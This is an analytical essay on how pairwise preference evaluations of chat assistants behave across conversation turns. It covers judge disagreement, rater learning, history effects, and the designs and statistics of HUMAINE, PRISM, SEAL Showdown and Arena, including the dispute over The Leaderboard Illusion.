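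These win rates also depend heavily on the judge. On 51 turns with replies from another model, GPT-5-mini preferred the edited history to deletion, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 preferred deletion. But in a separate check on 160 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with GPT-5-mini 87.5% of the time.

No people rated these replies. The judge's instructions came from Huang and colleagues, one of whom checked 80 verdicts made with those instructions and agreed with 74 on quality. But GPT-5 made those verdicts, and it was one of the three models that reversed the result. So neither study compared the judge used for the table's win rates with human preferences.

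### Raters learn as they go

By turn six, a rater who has compared the assistants five times already may have formed a view of them. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Each pair of replies gives the rater a noisy impression of which assistant is better, and the rater chooses according to the average of all the impressions so far. Averaging t impressions divides the noise by √t, so A's win rate at turn t is

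Φ(d√t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is A's true advantage divided by the noise in one impression. If A wins 60% at turn one, d is 0.25. Its win rate then rises to 67% at turn three and 73% at turn six, although its replies are no better than at the start.

Raters can accumulate evidence in this way only if fixed sides or a distinctive style let them tell which assistant wrote which reply.

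A researcher can test whether earlier comparisons cause the rise in A's win rate by varying when the comparisons begin. One group compares replies from turn one. The other group sees a single reply at each turn until turn six, and then compares two. If A's win rate at turn six is the same in both groups, the earlier comparisons did not cause the rise. The single replies should come from A and B in the same proportions as the replies kept in the first group's conversations. Otherwise, the groups' conversation histories will also differ in their mix of A and B replies. Showing saved turn-six pairs to new readers would be cheaper, but Finch and colleagues found that readers and participants often disagree for other reasons.

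Simulated users may not learn at all. In tests by Hong and colleagues with ordinary five-point scales, one model repeated the same set of four ratings after every reply in 82% of conversations with at least two rated turns. More detailed descriptions of each score seemed to reduce the problem, although the researchers tested these on different models. A flat curve from a simulated user may mean only that the simulator stopped updating its ratings.

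### Replies that get worse in conversation

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether models cope with long conversations. A model gets the same request twice, once by itself and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages on related topics, and GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. Because the model and the request are the same both times, neither the model's general ability nor the type of message can explain a difference. There is also no simulated user who could leave early. A win rate below 50% for the replies in conversation means that the conversation made the model's replies worse.

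Nine of the ten models tested scored below 50%. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored lowest, at 34%. GPT-5 Chat scored 40% and GPT-5.2 scored 48%. Only Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53%.

Assistants don't all get worse by the same amount. If they did, win rates between them would barely change. A second version of the test compares each model's reply in conversation with GPT-4's answer to the request alone. Its results can be compared with those of AlpacaEval, a standard test that uses the same requests without conversation.

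| Model | Win rate on the request alone | Win rate at the end of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% |

GPT-5 Chat's lead over GPT-4.1 shrinks from about five points to one, and Olmo's lead over Qwen shrinks from about ten points to under four. So a real difference in how models handle conversation can make a win rate change. Training also affects it. Fine-tuning a smaller Olmo model on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised its score against its own single-turn replies from 30% to 43%.

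The final request never needs the earlier conversation, so the test measures whether models get distracted by text they could ignore and doesn't measure whether they remember what they should. The comparison with a model's own single-turn reply also makes no correction for length, so a model that sensibly answers more briefly in the middle of a conversation could lose points if the judge favours longer replies.

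GPT-4 also wrote all the earlier replies, so each model had to continue from replies it had not written. Graf and colleagues repeated the test with earlier replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and scores changed by two points or less. But they did this only for six versions of one small Olmo model, and it does not show how models would do after their own replies. They read a random sample of 100 conversations to confirm that they made sense, but do not report checking the judge against human preferences.

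### History written by the rival

A model can perform better or worse when another model wrote the earlier turns of a conversation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models each write the last reply in conversations that the others had begun, and compared the results with conversations that each model had written alone. Programs, not human raters, scored the replies. On a three-turn test of following instructions, taking over changed a model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The change was significant at the 5% level in 18 of 72 pairings, compared with about four expected by chance.

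They also used a test with ten questions about a passage, scored from 0 to 100 by how many words the last answer shares with a reference answer. The published scores for two pairs of models show that inherited history can narrow or widen the gap between two models' scores.

| Who wrote the earlier answers | Gemini 3 Flash's lead over GPT-5-nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
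| Each model, in its own conversation | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| The leading model | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The trailing model | 7.6 | 1.5 |

GPT-5-nano did better after Gemini's answers than after its own, and Gemini did worse after GPT-5-nano's, so the gap between them narrowed when both continued from the same history, whichever of the two had written it. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse after Sonnet's answers, which widened Sonnet's lead. These are among the clearer cases, and most pairings on this test showed no significant effect.

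The gap in win rates may narrow more often with turn depth when one model is much stronger. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through agent tasks such as shopping and travel planning. Weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's. This held even among runs with the same successes and failures before the switch, so correct earlier results don't fully explain it. The models also picked up habits, such as writing more detailed search queries. Chat raters may not notice or value such habits, so the size of the effect on human win rates is unknown.

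A few of a model's earlier replies may cause most of the decline in its later ones. Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 conversations after replacing all of a model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement, and the final score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it was given the full task in one message. Most replacements made no difference, but 64% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some of these conversations would have improved on any second attempt, since the researchers had selected them for poor results. In a subset with one model, though, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. In a study of 38 conversations, one or two harmful replies could noticeably change the win rate at later turns.

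### Testing the effect of the last reply

When the winning reply stays in the conversation, assistant A will tend to win more often after its own replies than after assistant B's, even if the history has no effect. This is because A is more likely to have won the earlier turns when the topic or the rater favors it.

The remedy is to choose by coin toss which reply stays in the conversation, then split the next turn's results by which model wrote that reply. Suppose model A wins 65% of next-turn comparisons when its own reply was kept and 55% when model B's was. Because the choice was random, topics and raters are balanced on average, so the ten-point gap is an effect of the kept reply. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power takes about 375 independent ratings in each group.

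Even a ten-point effect of the previous reply would change the win rate only slightly with turn depth. If A wins 65% of comparisons after its own replies and 55% after B's, and the winning reply stays in the conversation, then aRwin share of x at one turn gives an expected win rate of 65x + 55(1 − x) percent at the next. Starting from 60%, the win rate rises to 61% and settles at 61.1%. If A instead won 55% after its own replies and 65% after B's, the win rate would settle at 59.1%. To explain a large change with turn depth, the effect would have to be much stronger or build up over several replies.

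A drawback of the coin toss is that raters must often continue from a reply they have just rejected. A study can limit this by tossing the coin at only one randomly chosen turn in each conversation. Either way, it should record which assistant wrote each reply, as Khraishi and colleagues also recommend for companies that switch models during a conversation. To learn how each assistant would do without its rival's replies, the researcher needs a separate own-history group, in which each assistant continues only from its own replies.

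### Turn depth is not conversation length

A win rate at turn six is based on raters' choices between two replies after five earlier exchanges, while a win rate for six-turn conversations is based on one verdict per conversation, covering all six turns. If raters in the drop-out example gave one verdict at the end, in line with their choices at each turn, A would win 40% of the two-turn conversations and 60% of the six-turn ones. A's win rate would then rise by 20 points when charted by conversation length but by ten when charted by turn, even though the raters' preferences stayed the same.

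Researchers can avoid part of this problem by assigning conversation length themselves. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, had 24 people ask two chatbots built on GPT-4 questions. One chatbot answered immediately, and the other first asked three, five or seven questions of its own. For topics that suit discussion, average satisfaction out of 5 was 3.6 with the immediate answer, 3.4 with three questions, 3.6 with five and 4.3 with seven.

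The difference between the immediate answer and seven questions was significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of several comparisons, and the average of 4.3 comes from 12 conversations with at most eight people. Online workers who read the conversations saw no large differences in quality. Even a firm result would show how satisfied people were with a whole conversation that included seven questions, not how they judged the reply at turn seven.

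A third kind of chart compares single replies that follow histories of different lengths, taken from different conversations. Hong and colleagues compared replies written with and without a short profile of the user. According to their judge, replies written with the profile won 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier conversation, 42.7% after one earlier turn, 41.5% after two or three, and 39.6% after four or more. They suggest that the conversation gradually reveals what the profile would have told the assistant. This is plausible, but each depth uses different conversations, and the win rate also varied by task, from 38.8% for professional look-ups to 50.2% for creative entertainment. If longer histories came more often from professional tasks, the mix of tasks alone would produce some of the decline.

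### Planning an analysis by turn

The researcher should choose the turn groups before seeing any win rates. One reasonable division is turn one, turns two and three, turns four to six, and everything later. Turn one belongs in its own group because there is no history yet. The other boundaries should depend on how long conversations are likely to be, which a pilot can show. The researcher should also merge in advance any groups that would have too few ratings.

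The report should give the numbers of ratings, conversations and raters in each group, and how many conversations ended there. In the drop-out example, readers would then see that the rise coincides with the loss of half the conversations. It also helps to give the share of messages that are new requests and, in shared-history studies, the share of ratings in which A wrote the previous reply.

The main result should then be a single trend test with clustered standard errors and an added term for the opening turn:

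log-odds of a win for A = a + b × turn + c × first turn

where "first turn" is 1 at turn one and 0 afterwards. The slope b then describes change after the opening, so an odd greeting cannot create a trend by itself.

The researcher should fit the same model again with a term for whether the conversation reached the last turn group. This term removes the false rise in the example with quick questions and longer tasks, but it creates a false fall in the example where B's replies settle the matter. If the slopes with and without the term are clearly different, the researcher cannot use the study to separate a change in preference from a change in who is still talking.

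Adjusting for the type of message can hide some of the harm a poor reply did, because a poor reply often causes the user's next message to be a correction. The plan should therefore name the slope without this adjustment as the main result and the adjusted slope as a check.

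## Studies with recruited panels

Recruited panels let researchers choose who judges the assistants. Researchers can pay people to stay for a minimum number of turns, record their age and background, and correct for groups that are too large or too small in the sample. Participants in two large panels, HUMAINE and PRISM, were recruited through Prolific, so people who don't do paid online studies are missing from both.

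HUMAINE's 23,404 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the United States. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an early account of the study, quotes instructions asking participants for a topic relevant to their own work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Participants sent the same messages to two assistants, labelled only Model A and Model B, and then judged which did the task better, communicated better, adapted better to the conversation, was more trustworthy and safe, and was the overall winner. They could declare a tie on any of these five questions.

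All five verdicts come at the end of the conversation, so HUMAINE has no win rates for single turns.

### What identical messages control

When both assistants receive the same messages, the rater can't ask one of them harder questions or give it more background. If the rater prefers A, the reason must be how the two assistants responded to those messages, apart from any position effect. The two conversations still differ in the assistants' own earlier replies.

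The control weakens as the replies diverge. In the dinner example, A offers a full menu while B asks how long the rater has to cook. If the rater types "half an hour", the message answers B's question but makes little sense as a reply to A. If the rater asks for a different dish on Tuesday, B has no menu to change. In both cases, one assistant's next reply suffers because the message was meant for the other. Ma and colleagues suspected the same problem in their experiment with five chatbots.

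Unlike HUMAINE, *PRISM-X* (2026) let participants message each model separately during a two-minute session. The researchers counted the messages and characters that each model received. A model with an error in its first reply received about 0.35 fewer messages. HUMAINE cannot detect this loss of interest because both assistants always receive the same number of messages. But when participants message the models separately, one that receives fewer messages also has fewer chances to recover, a problem that HUMAINE's design avoids.

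### How thin the data become

Petrova and colleagues report 119,890 judgements, five for each comparison, which makes about 24,000 comparisons. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, found that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five judgements, so they mostly record one general opinion. There were already signs of this in a pilot study, where 514 people rated assistants on 30 qualities and their ratings barely separated how well an assistant did a task from how well it reasoned.

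Twenty-eight assistants make 378 pairs, which leaves few comparisons for each.

| Data | Comparisons | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 23,978 | 63 |
| All participants, without ties on overall winner | about 21,600 | 57 |
| All participants, without ties on trust and safety | about 8,400 | 22 |
| One demographic group | 1,848 to 2,636 | 5 to 7 |

With 63 ratings per pair of assistants, an even split has a 95% interval from 38% to 62%. The 22 demographic groups overlap, since one person can belong to an age group, an ethnic group and a political group at once, so each group averages more than the three comparisons per pair that dividing 63 by 22 gives. That is still far too few to compare two assistants directly within a group. With six comparisons, four wins give a Wilson interval from 30% to 90%, and only six wins would exclude 50%.

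Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a later release of the data in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, keeping only 15 of its 33 assistants so that each group would have enough comparisons. The smallest of their four ethnic groups still had only 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of assistants.

The comparisons are also spread unevenly. HUMAINE chose pairs with a version of TrueSkill, a rating system from multiplayer games, which favours comparisons with an uncertain outcome. This ranks similarly strong assistants efficiently, but it makes raw win rates misleading, because a strong assistant is mostly compared with other strong ones and its win rate stays near 50%.

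The number of different people may be smaller than 23,404. Participants could return for further comparisons, but there were only 1.02 comparisons per reported participant. In an earlier abstract, Petrova and colleagues reported 21,352 participants, the same as the number of completed feedback forms in Prolific's early account. The reported total may be a count of sessions instead of people. If so, the ratings are more clustered than they appear.

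### What the statistical model adds

HUMAINE's ranking doesn't rely on single pairs. It combines each assistant's results against all its rivals, which amounts to about 1,700 comparisons per assistant overall and 130 to 190 within a group. For a comparison between assistants i and j, the model calculates an advantage for i:

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

θ is an assistant's overall strength. u is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. For a white Labour supporter aged 60, uᵢ adds up assistant i's adjustments for white people, Labour supporters and people over 55. Davidson's model then converts η into the chances of a win, a loss and a tie.

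The model estimates these adjustments by partial pooling, which keeps small groups from producing extreme rankings. Pooling doesn't make up for a lack of data, so a group with unusual tastes and few data points will look more typical than it is.

The model's prior also favours small differences. Before any data are included, it implies that a typical group adjustment changes a win rate by about 2 points near an even split, with only about a 5% chance that typical adjustments exceed 6 or 7 points. This is a reasonable starting point, and thousands of comparisons can outweigh it, but small estimated differences are not independent proof that groups agree.

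Petrova and colleagues then weight the age groups by their share of the population. Suppose an assistant wins 60% of comparisons among young adults, 55% among the middle-aged and 45% among older people. In a sample with equal thirds, its win rate is 53.3%. If the population is 28% young, 32% middle-aged and 40% older, the weighted rate is 52.4%. Weighting changes the result by less than a percentage point, even though the age groups differ by up to 15 points.

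Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it uses. It assumes that Prolific participants over 55 have the same preferences as other people over 55, which is doubtful, since people who take paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers. The paper describes the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must have another source.

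The model also assumes that the three adjustments add up, so that being older has the same effect on Democrats as on Republicans. Petrova and colleagues checked this with tie rates. Combinations of characteristics accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics, and the largest departure from addition was 8.5 points. But some combinations had very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK made only 26, and a tie rate of 10% from 26 comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points. The check is also indirect, because two groups can have the same tie rate while preferring different assistants.

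The model has no term for the individual rater, so it treats repeated ratings by one person as independent. It also has no term for the side on which an assistant appeared. Like any Bradley–Terry model, it gives each assistant a single strength for a given combination of rater groups. Khalaf and colleagues point out that when preferences don't fit on a single scale, such a model may fail to rank first an assistant that beats every rival head to head. The 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the 28 assistants therefore depends on the model's assumptions. Its lead was clear enough that modest violations of those assumptions would probably not change the winner, but many lower-ranked assistants were statistically indistinguishable even before accounting for these problems.

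### Ties and age differences

In HUMAINE, 65% of ratings on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The assistants may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations may not have raised these issues, as when someone asks about a recipe. Raters had no "does not apply" button, so a tie could mean either. Prolific acknowledges the second possibility, which is likely because GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking. The tie rate is therefore poor evidence that the assistants are equally safe.

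Older participants declared ties more often. The tie rate for overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those over 55, and the rate for task performance rose from 32% to 39%. On communication style, all age groups declared ties in 17–20% of comparisons. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell assistants apart on usefulness. Older participants may also have asked about different things, and they may have seen different pairs of assistants because each group had its own TrueSkill tournament.

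An assistant's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among the youngest Americans but fifth among those over 55, and second among the youngest Britons but tenth among those over 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older raters than among younger ones.

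Some of this movement must be noise, because assistants with similar strengths swap places easily. But the political and ethnic groups were about as large as the age groups, so noise alone would be unlikely to move ranks twice as far for age. Partial pooling makes this comparison less reliable, because it shrinks the adjustments more for characteristics that seem to matter little. A better check would be to shuffle the age labels among participants many times, refit the model each time, and see how often the ranks move by at least 2.8 places.

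Even a real age difference would not show that age itself changes what people want from an assistant, because participants chose their own subjects and the statistical model doesn't adjust for them. If older people asked more about health and an assistant was weak on health, it would rank lower among older people even if people of all ages rated its health answers the same.

### Whether demographics matter

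The June 2026 report seems to contradict these findings. It concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. But it also reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain. According to Prolific, a tendency too weak to predict one person's vote can still change a ranking when averaged over thousands of people.

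A 10-point difference in win rate between two age groups can explain only a small share of the variation in individual choices. Suppose the groups are equally large, and assistant A wins 55% of comparisons in one and 45% in the other. If each choice is scored 1 for A and 0 for its rival, the variance of a single choice is 0.25. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of that, or 1%. Someone who knew a rater's age group could guess the choice correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%.

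The same difference is large in a ranking. If 28 assistants had win rates spread evenly from 35% to 65%, neighbours would be 1.1 points apart, and a shift of 5 points would move an assistant four or five places. The average shift of 2.8 places between age groups would require a change of only about 3 points in win rate, so both findings could be true.

But the report's 1% comes from predicting how much participants write in their optional comments, not which assistant they choose. The report also found almost no link between demographic groups and styles of judging, meaning how participants' answers to the specific questions fit with their overall choice. Two people can judge in the same style, or write comments of the same length, and still prefer different assistants. The report's more relevant finding is that information about raters did not improve its predictions of their choices, but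 it gives no separate figure for demographics.

The explanation is therefore plausible but untested. Prolific could test it by fitting the ranking model with and without the demographic adjustments and comparing how well each version predicts votes not used in fitting. It could also report how many percentage points each pair's win rate differs by between age groups, which would be easier to interpret than ranks.

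Prolific sells access to participants, so it benefits if readers conclude that public voting sites are unrepresentative and that recruited samples are the remedy. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* presents HUMAINE as a tool for AI companies and says the company's pool of verified participants makes such evaluations fair and reliable. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the 1% finding hardly helps to sell demographic samples. Outsiders can check some of the work, since the votes are public and Khalaf and colleagues have reanalysed them. But Prolific says it does not release the conversations, to keep developers from tuning their models to them, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the preferred replies were accurate.

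### Why PRISM's later turns cannot compare models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), and 1,396 of them held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The study included samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, chosen to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. It is not fully independent of HUMAINE, because the two studies used the same recruitment company and one of HUMAINE's authors is acknowledged in the PRISM paper for advice given as a Prolific consultant.

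Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial. In the first turn, up to four models answered the same message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the site recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. Only the model with the highest score continued the conversation. From the second turn on, the participant rated two replies from that model, which differed only because language models generate text partly at random.

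PRISM therefore compares models only at turn one. A preference at any later turn shows which of two samples from the same model a person liked better. The conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so more than two-thirds of the 27,172 rated turns contain no comparison between models. These later turns are still useful for training a model to produce the better of its own replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture (2025)* describes another multi-turn preference dataset with the same limitation, since a single Llama model generated all the candidate replies in the later turns.

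Tracking the chosen model's scores from turn to turn would also mislead. Suppose four models are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 21 points above average by chance. The chosen model's score varies randomly again at turn two, so it is expected to fall by about 21 points even though the model is as good as before. A fall in PRISM's scores after the first turn is therefore not evidence that models get worse in conversation.

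The first turns show how preferences vary between people and subjects. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations on controversial subjects and much lower when participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This supports the concern that HUMAINE's age differences could come partly from the subjects discussed. Rankings also varied by region. One model rose seven places in Africa and another fell seven in Asia, but the regional samples are small.

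Rankings from 100 randomly chosen participants were noisy, and the ten leading models were hard to separate, as expected with only about 15 comparisons for each of the 210 pairs of models. In 40 cases where at least two people had rated the same reply to the same message, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* also found an average gap of 35 points between the highest and lowest scores. Some of that gap arises because people use the slider differently, so Kirk and colleagues convert scores into wins within each conversation before ranking the models.

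Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone, because even the most popular one was the top choice of only 45% of American participants who saw it. But those participants chose among four models, so chance would give 25%. Under the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to several options, a model that wins 45% of the time against three equally popular rivals would win about 71% of two-way comparisons with them. That is a strong lead for a pairwise study, although many people still prefer another model.

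### Correctness, long use and benefit

Raters often can't tell whether a reply is correct, and HUMAINE's automated analysis of the conversations doesn't check either. GPT-4.1 judged that 92.6% of the conversations achieved the user's goal, but it was instructed to assess whether the user seemed to get what they wanted, not to check facts. A conversation could therefore score highly even if it left the user satisfied with a wrong answer.

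A single session also can't show how people will feel about an assistant after longer use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 Prolific participants talk to a language model about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants the model had access to earlier sessions, for some it had access to their survey answers, and for the rest it had neither. Participants' perceptions of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed over the five days, and repeated exposure accounted for more of the change than personalisation did.

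The study did not compare rival assistants, so it cannot show whether longer use would reverse a preference. It also did not include people who answered the same questionnaires without talking to a model, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day or from the daily change of topic. The results describe only people who completed all five sessions.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check on whether highly rated conversations change behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The decision was binding, so the study measured more than stated intentions.

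Participants rated the chatbot's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher than human advice for quality, trustworthiness and how convincing it was. They also said the chatbot had changed their minds slightly more. But average donations did not differ significantly between participants who talked to the chatbot (£25.8), those who talked to a person (£28.3) and those who got no advice (£30.4).

The chatbot may still have had an effect. The 95% interval for the difference between chatbot advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the data are compatible with the chatbot reducing donations by a third. When they named an amount, the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same one (£36.7 and £35.9), which gave participants little reason to act differently. Since no donation is objectively correct, the study cannot show which group received better advice.

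The result shows that ratings can differ greatly without a detectable difference in behaviour. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons, which may explain much of its advantage in the ratings. Two chatbots would usually differ less than this chatbot and the human advisers did. To find out whether the preferred assistant also helps people more, researchers would have to assign each participant to one assistant at random and then measure an outcome, such as whether they chose a cheaper loan or remembered the right dose of a medicine.

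## Comparisons inside live chat services

Users of a live chat service come with their own questions, so they vote on conversations that mostly would have happened anyway, whereas people in a recruited panel hold conversations because researchers ask them to. However, researchers who run comparisons in a live service lose most of their control over who votes, at what point, and after what history.

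### A challenger in the middle of a conversation

SEAL Showdown runs inside a chat application where registered users can talk to any of several assistants and switch between them at any time. The application occasionally offers a comparison between the assistant in use and a challenger. Users who accept see one reply from each, without names, and vote. The application then reveals the names and suggests switching to the winner. The conversation continues from the winning reply, or from the reply of the assistant already in use if there is a tie.

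To reduce bias, Scale AI lets users skip a comparison only before they see either reply. If they could read both replies first, many would probably skip when the two seemed equally good, and the remaining votes would exaggerate the differences between assistants. Some selection remains, because people who are in a hurry or happy with their assistant may skip more often. Scale AI doesn't report how many comparisons users skipped.

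### The advantage of the assistant already in use

The assistant already in use, the incumbent, could have an advantage even if its next reply is no better than the challenger's. The user often picked it, perhaps because it suits the task. It has usually written much of the conversation, so its next reply will match the earlier ones, and the user may recognise it even if it isn't named. It could also be at a disadvantage if the user is tired of its mistakes.

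None of this would distort the ranking much if every assistant were the incumbent equally often, but Showdown's users talked to GPT-4.1 far more than to any other assistant. Scale AI evens out the number of comparisons each assistant gets by favouring pairs that need more votes. But it has to offer each pair to someone already talking to one of the two, so a popular assistant will still be the incumbent in most of its comparisons.

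If incumbency adds 5 percentage points to an assistant's win rate and being the challenger subtracts 5, an assistant that is the incumbent in 80% of its comparisons will have a win rate that is 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 percentage points too high. Near an even split, this equals about 21 rating points. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first on Showdown, 19 rating points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 in second.

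Scale AI therefore adds a term for incumbency to its Bradley–Terry regression. One way to write the model is

log-odds that the left reply wins = β(left) − β(right) + a + c × u

where β is an assistant's strength, a is the side effect, and u is 1 if the incumbent is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The regression can separate c from the strengths because the same two assistants meet in both roles. If c were 0.2, an incumbent would win 55% of comparisons against an equally strong challenger.

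The technical report doesn't give the size of this term, so readers can't tell whether incumbency is worth one percentage point or ten. A single term is also accurate only if every incumbent benefits equally. If one assistant's users are unusually loyal, the correction will be too small for that assistant and too large for others.

Arena has found a similar effect. In early 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-assistant chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Users return to their original chat after voting (Arena, 2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users favoured the reply on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both biases with extra regression terms when it began counting the votes in May 2026, but it doesn't give their sizes either.

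This is better evidence of an incumbent's advantage than Showdown's term, because chance decides whether one of the two models comes from the same organisation as the earlier replies. It still doesn't show the cause. The user chose the original model and may like that organisation's style, or the earlier replies may help a related model write a better next reply. Arena could separate the two explanations by sometimes having a randomly chosen model write the earlier turns.

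The preference for the left is also unexpected, since ordinary chat comparisons suggested only a small position effect. People interrupted during a task may click the nearest button to get back to work. If so, interrupting them for votes gives researchers more realistic conversations but less careful votes.

### How many turns Arena's voters see

In Arena's usual format, both assistants are anonymous from the start and users decide when to vote. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper on the site, explains that users who can't choose after the first replies may continue until they can. Most users vote after the first replies. Conversations in the paper averaged 1.3 turns, and Chen and colleagues' figure of 86% single-turn votes comes from roughly the same period.

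*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from LMArena (as Arena was then called), gives newer figures from a redesigned site that opened in May 2025. The redesign let users continue a chat after voting, with two newly drawn models. About 70% of votes were the first in their chat, and 17.8% of those first votes came after more than one turn. So only about 58% of all votes (0.70 × 0.822) were on replies to an opening message. In the rest, the models had earlier conversation to take into account. Arena's ranking therefore depends less on first replies than the 86% figure suggests, at least for votes since the redesign.

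Arena also publishes a multi-turn ranking. Li, Chiang and colleagues define this category only as "Conversations with multiple turns" in *Chatbot Arena Categories*. The definition doesn't specify whether a vote counts as multi-turn if the user sent one message to the current pair of models but had already talked to an earlier pair. It also groups two-turn conversations with twenty-turn ones.

A change of rank in this category may be noise, because the category has far fewer votes than the full text ranking. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) based its text ranking on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. If the votes were independent and evenly spread, each model would have about 43,000, enough for an interval of about ±3 points. With 18% of the votes, the interval would be about ±8 points,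 and a seven-point lead could not be distinguished from a tie. New models at the top usually have fewer votes than average, so their intervals are even wider.

Because users can vote whenever they like, single-turn and multi-turn rankings can also differ because of why people kept talking. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 chats one opening reply is clearly better, so the user votes at once, and A wins 70% of these votes. In the other 400, the first replies seem equal, so the user continues, and A wins 50%. A's win rate is then 20 points lower in multi-turn conversations, although A handles long conversations as well as its rival.

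### When later votes change the ranking

LMArena's analysis of the redesigned site provides the best evidence that the ranking changes later in a chat. When LMArena counted all votes instead of only the first in each chat, the scores of all Gemini models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 fell, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. LMArena suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is strong in longer conversations.

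The chat history that models inherit is another possible cause. When one reply wins, both new models continue from it. After a tie, each continues from the previous reply on its own side, so their histories differ. LMArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less in chats where the previous winner was also a Gemini model, and concludes that Gemini models do better after other Gemini models' replies.

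This fits Khraishi and colleagues' finding that a model can do better or worse after another model's turns. But the Gemini chats are a selected group, because the same user had just preferred a Gemini reply on the same topic. A Gemini model was therefore more likely to win again, whatever effect the history had. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Users had also seen the models' names after their first vote, which could help them recognise a familiar style in the second. Choosing at random which reply stays in the chat would remove the selection.

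### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. They objected mainly to private testing of unreleased models, unequal access to users' data, and the silent removal of some models. A developer that privately tests many versions and publishes the one with the highest score benefits from luck as well as quality.

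Arena replied that this benefit is small, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 50 versions were equally good, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, and the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average, or somewhat less with ties. Arena also pointed out that a chart showing gains of over 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the critics had chosen.

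An advantage of 11 points raises a win rate from 50% to only 51.6%, but it is larger than the seven-point gap between first and second place in November 2026, and developers advertise their rank. The advantage also takes time to disappear. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before a release with 2,000 from after it, 60% of the advantage remains, or about 7 points. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Its changelog records a similar "preliminary" label from September 2025. Excluding the pre-release votes would solve the problem more completely.

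Arena's objections are convincing on several other points. The scores of 1,069 and 1,054 that Singh and colleagues received when they submitted the same model twice differ by less than one standard error. Their estimate that training on Arena data can improve results by 112% came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so it doesn't measure how much such training would help with human voters. Some benefit is still likely, since training on Arena users' questions should help a model answer similar ones.

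Arena's reply is weaker on fairness. Arena says that every developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large developers test more because they build more models. Equal rules still favor companies that can afford more tests. Arena also confirms that it shows the best models more often, which improves the service for users but collects more votes and conversations about those models.

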